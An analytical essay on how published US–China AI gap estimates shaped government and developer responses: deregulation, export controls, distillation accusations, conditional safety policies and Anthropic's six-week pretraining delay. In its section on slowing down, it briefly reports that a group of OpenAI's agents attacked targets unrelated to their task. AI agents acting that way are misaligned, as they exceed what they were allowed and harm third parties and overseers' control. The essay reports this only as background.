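Chinese publications use American measurements. The day after Stanford released its AI Index, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) summarised it for Chinese business readers. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) calls the AI Index data-driven and one of the most comprehensive publications in the field. China Daily's October story on the narrowing gap relied on Bloomberg Intelligence and Stanford and did not mention CAISI.

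It is hard to tell whether this reflects distrust of the US government or a preference for flattering results, because CAISI's estimate is both official and the least favourable to China. *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), published by the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, suggests that both matter. It is a translation of another CNAS report, which puts China three to 12 months behind. Huxiu's editors warned readers that the report did not represent objective fact and asked them to read it critically, but the headline presents it as a rare admission by American hawks that they are losing on two fronts.

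American officials are also unwilling to rely on Chinese figures. CAISI retested DeepSeek's model and published the difference between its results and DeepSeek's. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that much of China's "apparent progress" comes from capabilities extracted from American models, so it can accept a high Chinese score as accurate and still discount it as evidence of China's own progress.

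There is little evidence that Chinese developers exaggerate their scores more than American ones do. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same models and benchmarks. The developers' scores were 5 percentage points higher on average, and the size of this excess did not differ significantly between the two countries. A sample of that size could miss a small difference, but the result gives no reason to trust Chinese scores less than American ones. The study also estimated the national gap at 1.4 to 6.8 per cent, depending on the metric.

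Accounts of the past gap also vary. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) says China went from up to five years behind to a few months behind. Epoch AI's largest measured lag since 2023 is 14 months. An exaggerated past lag makes the catch-up look faster than it was, which could alarm a leader even if the current figure is right.

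### Shared knowledge or a menu

The two sides agree on some points. All of these estimates put the United States ahead overall, and the 2026 estimates given in months range from about six weeks to a year. The two sides also partly agree on where China is weakest. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese state research institute, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. CAISI's results show much the same pattern, and DeepSeek's account of its September model partly matches it.

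For the size of the gap, however, people can choose the published figure that suits their argument. An American who wants looser rules can cite 2.7 per cent, and one who wants time for testing can cite eight months. A Chinese official can use the same two figures to argue that China has nearly won or that it needs to spend more. The choice of figure makes a large difference in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Under the same assumptions, the model gives a 33 per cent chance of disaster for a gap of eight months and an 83 per cent chance for a gap of two months.

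That model also assumes that both sides know the size of the gap and know that the other knows it. But CAISI estimates the gap at eight months and DeepSeek at three to six, so Washington and Beijing each still have to guess which figure, if either, the other accepts. Publication has therefore removed less of the uncertainty than the number of published figures suggests.

A test that both governments could accept would probably need hidden tasks from institutes in both countries, with each side committing to its tasks before seeing any results. If the American and Chinese tasks gave similar gaps, neither government could easily dismiss the figure as the other's propaganda. Otherwise, the difference between the two figures would at least be public.

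## How governments and developers have responded to published gaps

Most of the evidence on how people react to a shrinking gap comes from the releases of two Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1 on 20 January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Within days of each release, many Americans concluded that China was much closer to the United States in AI than they had thought.

Neither case isolates the effect of publicity, because the US government was reacting to the models themselves as well as to their rankings. The order of events helps somewhat, since a gap report can't have caused a response that began before it came out.

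### Speeding up

R1 came out on the day President Trump took office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Transformer reports that David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump "was right to rescind" the order. But Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke it, so R1 only strengthened the argument for a decision he had already made.

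The AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further, calling for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of data centres and less AI regulation by the states. R1 probably made it easier to win support for this programme, but a new administration with close ties to technology investors might well have adopted it anyway. The plan also gave CAISI the task of evaluating Chinese models, so some of the published gaps exist because the US government was already worried about the race.

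Chinese leaders also wanted to move faster, although R1 was good news for them. At a Politburo session in April 2025, President Xi Jinping told officials to recognise the remaining gaps and redouble their efforts, according to state media. He also asked for early warning systems for AI risks.

Beijing has not behaved as if it were racing to develop AI as fast as possible. Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience in China, notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that when Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government made its companies seek approval before buying any. Remarks by Commerce Secretary Lutnick suggested that none had been sold. A government that cared only about speed would have wanted the chips, but Beijing also wants a domestic chip industry. Transformer adds that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, and that the government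 has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power.

Chinese companies have tried to keep up by using their chips more efficiently. Chan describes how heavily they rely on "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of a model for each piece of text. This is racing, but it shows no sign of weaker safety testing, and the chip shortage explains it better than any gap report does.

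### Cutting safety

Companies rarely publish how long they test a model, so there is less evidence on safety. A week after R1's release, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called it impressive and wrote on X that "we will pull up some releases". Developers rarely admit that a Chinese model has changed their schedule. OpenAI's next model, o3-mini, came out on schedule on 31 January. Altman had announced on 17 January, before R1's release, that it would be ready in about two weeks.

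In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days. Its sources blamed competition, and the rivals the newspaper named were Meta, Google and xAI, all American. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient. If the sources were right, this is the clearest case of a developer cutting safety testing because of a race. The cut came within months of R1's release, but the pressure seems to have come from inside the United States.

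Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index shortly after its release but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, ABC News reported. Large models take months to train, so the four American companies had probably begun most of this work before Kimi K3 appeared. They could still have shortened the final tests, but the release dates would not show this, and there is no similar record of testing.

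*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. A video report accompanying *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) explained that the government lifted its export controls on the Anthropic models after the company added safeguards. The restrictions came a month after CAISI had put the American lead at eight months. Officials may have felt they had time to spare, but their main worry was hackers, and they might have done the same with a lead of two months.

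Testing may also cost too little for a national gap to have much effect on whether companies do it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that tests like those of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofit evaluators, would add about 0.1 per cent to the cost of training a leading model. People working in AI labs suggested 1 per cent, after including complexity, staff and delay. A company that skipped the tests would gain very little on China. These estimates don't cover the slowdowns of months or years that some people now propose, which would sacrifice much more speed.

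### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies both address what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, says that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

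A rival can trigger this OpenAI clause however far behind it is, because the clause depends on how dangerous the rival's released system is. Gap reports contain some of the evidence needed to establish that danger. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, they reported its cyber skills and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. If Kimi K3 had scored much higher on cyber skills, the report would have supplied much of the evidence that OpenAI's condition requires.

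In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause training if its safeguards fell too far behind its models' capabilities. It dropped this unilateral commitment in the February 2026 revision, and now promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Under a rule like this, a safety decision depends partly on the measured gap. If the company thinks the risk is significant and believes it leads by several months, it should delay. If a new estimate then shows that a competitor has caught up, the company may proceed, even though its own model is just as dangerous as before. An estimate that wrongly shows a narrow gap could therefore lead the company to skip a delay it would otherwise have made.

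Delaying a release also reduces the lead that justified the delay. A company that is three months ahead and delays by six weeks loses about half its lead if its rivals keep going. The next comparison of release dates will show the smaller lead, and the company will find it harder to justify another delay for an equally serious risk. This resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

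Such clauses can reasonably be defended. If a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones may reach the dangerous stage first, and the pause will have made nobody safer. Anthropic's leaders also judge for themselves who is ahead and don't have to follow any outside measurement. They will usually be looking at another American company, so the national gap matters to the rule mostly when a Chinese developer is the closest rival or when officials cite China as a reason not to require every company to delay.

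### Holding China back

The most common response to both releases was to demand limits on China, though many of those demands predated the models. On 6 January 2025, two weeks before R1, Amodei (2025), the chief executive of Anthropic, co-wrote a Wall Street Journal article calling for strong export controls because China was trying to catch up. After R1, he wrote that such controls were "even more existentially important than they were a week ago" (quoted in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology).

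Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably China's most capable developer for over a year. He said that one Chinese company had now joined the three to five American ones able to build a model at or near the frontier. He also accepted the argument that safety legislation could let China jump ahead. DeepSeek's R1 model made him more insistent about a policy he already wanted, but he had followed the company so closely that he would have learned little from a public ranking.

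The U.S. government did not steadily tighten its rules on chip sales to China, as it probably would have if a narrowing AI gap had been driving policy. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, allowed them again in July during trade talks, and later permitted sales of the more powerful H200.

Officials' beliefs about what winning means explain the changes better. Biden's advisers feared that the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance, so they tried to deny China the chips to build it. Sacks, by contrast, said America would win if "the world runs on the American technology stack". On that view, it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own.

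Kimi K3 drew a more hostile reaction. Within days, Axios reported that the model had revived earlier efforts in parts of the US administration to impose de facto bans on foreign open models, according to a story in China's state-run Global Times (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). By the end of July, people in Silicon Valley were debating such bans (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*).

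Much of the pressure came from competition for sales. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026) reported that many companies preferred Chinese models because they were cheaper, though the best American models were more powerful. American developers would therefore have had a commercial reason to want restrictions, regardless of the size of the gap. Chow found Washington divided over how tightly to control access to American models, whether to restrict Chinese models in the United States, and how to get more of the world to use American AI. Chow quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as saying, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

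On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand and of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Stan (2026) reported the accusation in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* and noted that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Kratsios accepted ordinary distillation as legitimate but said Moonshot had hidden its activity by switching between ways of accessing the American models.

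In September three US security agencies issued an advisory that accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale". Reuters later quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique.

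The dispute affects how officials might respond to a narrow gap. An official who thinks China caught up through its own research may conclude that American developers must move faster, while one who thinks it caught up by copying will want to guard American models. In the second case, a faster American release might only give China something better to copy. The advisory therefore gave Washington a way to respond strongly to a small gap without asking anyone to test less.

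Companies have also acted on their own. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on behalf of Anthropic that the company had stopped serving firms majority-owned by entities based in China and other restricted regions, wherever those firms operated. Chhabra called chips and chip-making tools the most important controllable factor in whether China could close the gap.

The official test of Kimi K3 came out about a week after the model, when arguments over bans and chips had already begun. Those arguments continued even though the test placed the model well below the American frontier in cyber skills. The result may have reassured some officials in private, but it covered only one kind of capability and did not address the complaints about copying, smuggled chips and lost customers.

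### Slowing down and seeking agreement

In September 2026, the American lead in AI looked very small to many readers. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that it was "narrow and fragile". Yet that month, the head of a leading American AI company asked the industry to slow down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for pacing AI development. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Neither reason concerned China's position. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek coordination with China. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous could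 greatly reduce the risk.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported the idea within days, according to Parekh, while Huang had already spoken against slowing. The industry's largest call for restraint came when reports of a vanishing lead were common. That timing is hard to explain if a narrow gap reliably pushes developers to take more risks, though it doesn't show that the reports made anyone more careful.

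Concern about China limited how far Amodei was willing to slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his essay's warning that a Chinese lead would endanger the world, and explains its rule that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead. That rule would allow a slowdown of about eight months by CAISI's estimate, but only two by the estimate that could be read from DeepSeek's own benchmark scores. The choice of estimate therefore matters a great deal under this rule, although Bauschard doubts that a general lead means much, and asks which capabilities it covers, how long it will last and whether it could change the outcome of a conflict.

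The essay also proposed that Washington keep chips and chip-making equipment from China. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Beijing would understandably distrust a plan that makes the United States safer by keeping China further behind.

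*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) reports that President Trump was posting about winning the AI race that same week. But when Xi visited Washington later in September, the two governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A White House accord on superintelligence also supported outside evaluators in American companies. China's state security minister had recently warned that AI could help attackers exploit software flaws, naming Claude and GPT as examples, so both governments had reasons to talk regardless of who was ahead.

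### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) both led with the news.

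Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the start of training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because, by his account, only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

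Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of a six-to-12-month lead, but it would be almost half of a three-month lead over another American company. If Amodei's figures are right, Anthropic risked a much larger share of its lead over domestic rivals than the United States risked of its lead over China. The national gap might have made the decision easier to defend in Washington, but the domestic lead constrained it more.

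Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much the delay and two related measures would achieve.

| Measure | Estimated effect (median) |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
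| 14-day wait, kept up as AI research speeds up | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

A six-week delay gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep improving their methods and existing models, so they start the postponed run better prepared. Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low, and all these estimates are very uncertain. Even so, the delay is weak evidence that a leader will give up much of its lead. Its main value may be the time it gives Anthropic's security staff to protect the model from theft.

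The longer waiting period could use up most of a six-month American lead, leaving between one and 2.5 months if American developers lost 3.5 to five months and Chinese ones lost none. Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead could provide. The AI Futures Project would therefore pause research now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and negotiate a joint slowdown.

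The United States may have more room to slow down when the gap is measured in computing power. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China. As AI takes over more research, Parrack argues, this computing power will serve as extra researchers and workers, so a country with that advantage could slow down and speed up again if it had to. Parrack also considers the possibilities that China pools its computing power or that export controls fail, either of which could weaken the argument.

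Anthropic's motives for the delay are hard to separate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had pointed out beforehand that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has a commercial interest in a slowdown that preserves the current ranking, though a delay by the leader alone does not do that. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had reached a natural break between training runs. Another guessed that developers had become less worried about China because they had made distillation harder. If correct, the second explanation would fit the idea that a wide gap makes a leader more careful.

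Politics was also changing, with Democrats set to take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). A company that expects new rules has reason to show that it can restrain itself, or to help write them. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a section on OpenAI also wanting to slow down, which suggests that Anthropic's motives were not unique to it.

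### Who benefits from talk of a race

Technology companies were using China as an argument against regulation before anyone published regular estimates of the gap. Transformer cites Mark Zuckerberg, who told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition could make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2017 Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch.

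The lobbying grew with the industry. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan and used the rivalry to support requests on data centres, government purchasing and copyright. Later that year Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund that raised over $100 million. Among other things, it opposed policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

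A published gap helps companies in this kind of campaign, but they don't need one. They can also use the same rivalry to argue for opposite policies. Nvidia, which sells chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which sells access to its models, wants to keep the chips from China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University observes that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Graylin thinks the loudest believers in a decisive lead are AI companies and investors who want lighter regulation and more public money. He argues that the existing export controls have failed and should be loosened, citing a gap of only two to three months.

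The competition can be real despite these interests. In May 2026 Anthropic published *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, which argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules, and that they have a large advantage in computing power which they could easily waste. The ChinAI newsletter issue *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's confidence to religious faith. But Anthropic gave up Chinese-owned customers, which is some evidence that it is sincere. Graylin and Bauschard both criticise the race story but accept that the rivalry is real. Transformer, whose main funder supports work on catastrophic risks, grants that some who tell the story have legitimate concerns.

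How a government describes the AI race can also affect its rival. A Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the opening line of the AI Action Plan, about a race for "global dominance", made it harder for people in China to argue for safety guardrails, according to Transformer. That line contained no estimate of the gap. To avoid this effect, officials would have to change how the government talks about the figures, since accurate numbers in a speech about dominance will probably not reassure anyone.

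### How the three positions fare

Most of the support for the view that publicity raises risk comes from what people said. Sacks used R1 to defend deregulation, and Altman promised faster releases. But the executive order was already under way, o3-mini arrived on schedule, and OpenAI's testers reportedly had less time because of competition from American companies. After Kimi K3, the easiest responses to document are restrictions on China and calls for a slower industry. Publicity might still have shortened tests that nobody reported, and under Anthropic's policy, a narrow gap could remove a reason to delay.

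The evidence that measurement calms rivals is no stronger. The US government kept threatening Moonshot after its own evaluators had found Kimi K3 well behind in cyber skills. The best evidence for a calming effect is that Amodei cited a lead of six to 12 months to explain why a six-week delay was possible but had a serious downside. Believing it had a comfortable lead may have made his company somewhat more careful, but this did not reassure commentators in Beijing, who took it to mean that the leader intended to stay ahead.

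Beliefs about how much a small lead matters explain some policy differences that gap figures cannot. Biden's advisers and Sacks both wanted to beat China, but they disagreed about chips because they disagreed about whether an early lead in AGI would last. This only partly fits the argument of Emery-Xu and colleagues. Their model predicts more caution when a small lead is worth little, but the Trump administration, which doubted AGI was near, removed safety rules. It expected to win through sales and adoption and saw regulation as an obstacle to both.

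In all these cases, the figures came out at about the same time as a new model, a new government or a safety incident. A gap report about models already on the market would be a better test, because only the measurement would be new. NIST's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek came close to this. Lutnick used it to warn against relying on foreign AI, a step towards holding China back. To find out whether such reports also affect safety, researchers would need developers' planned release dates and testing times from before and after each report.
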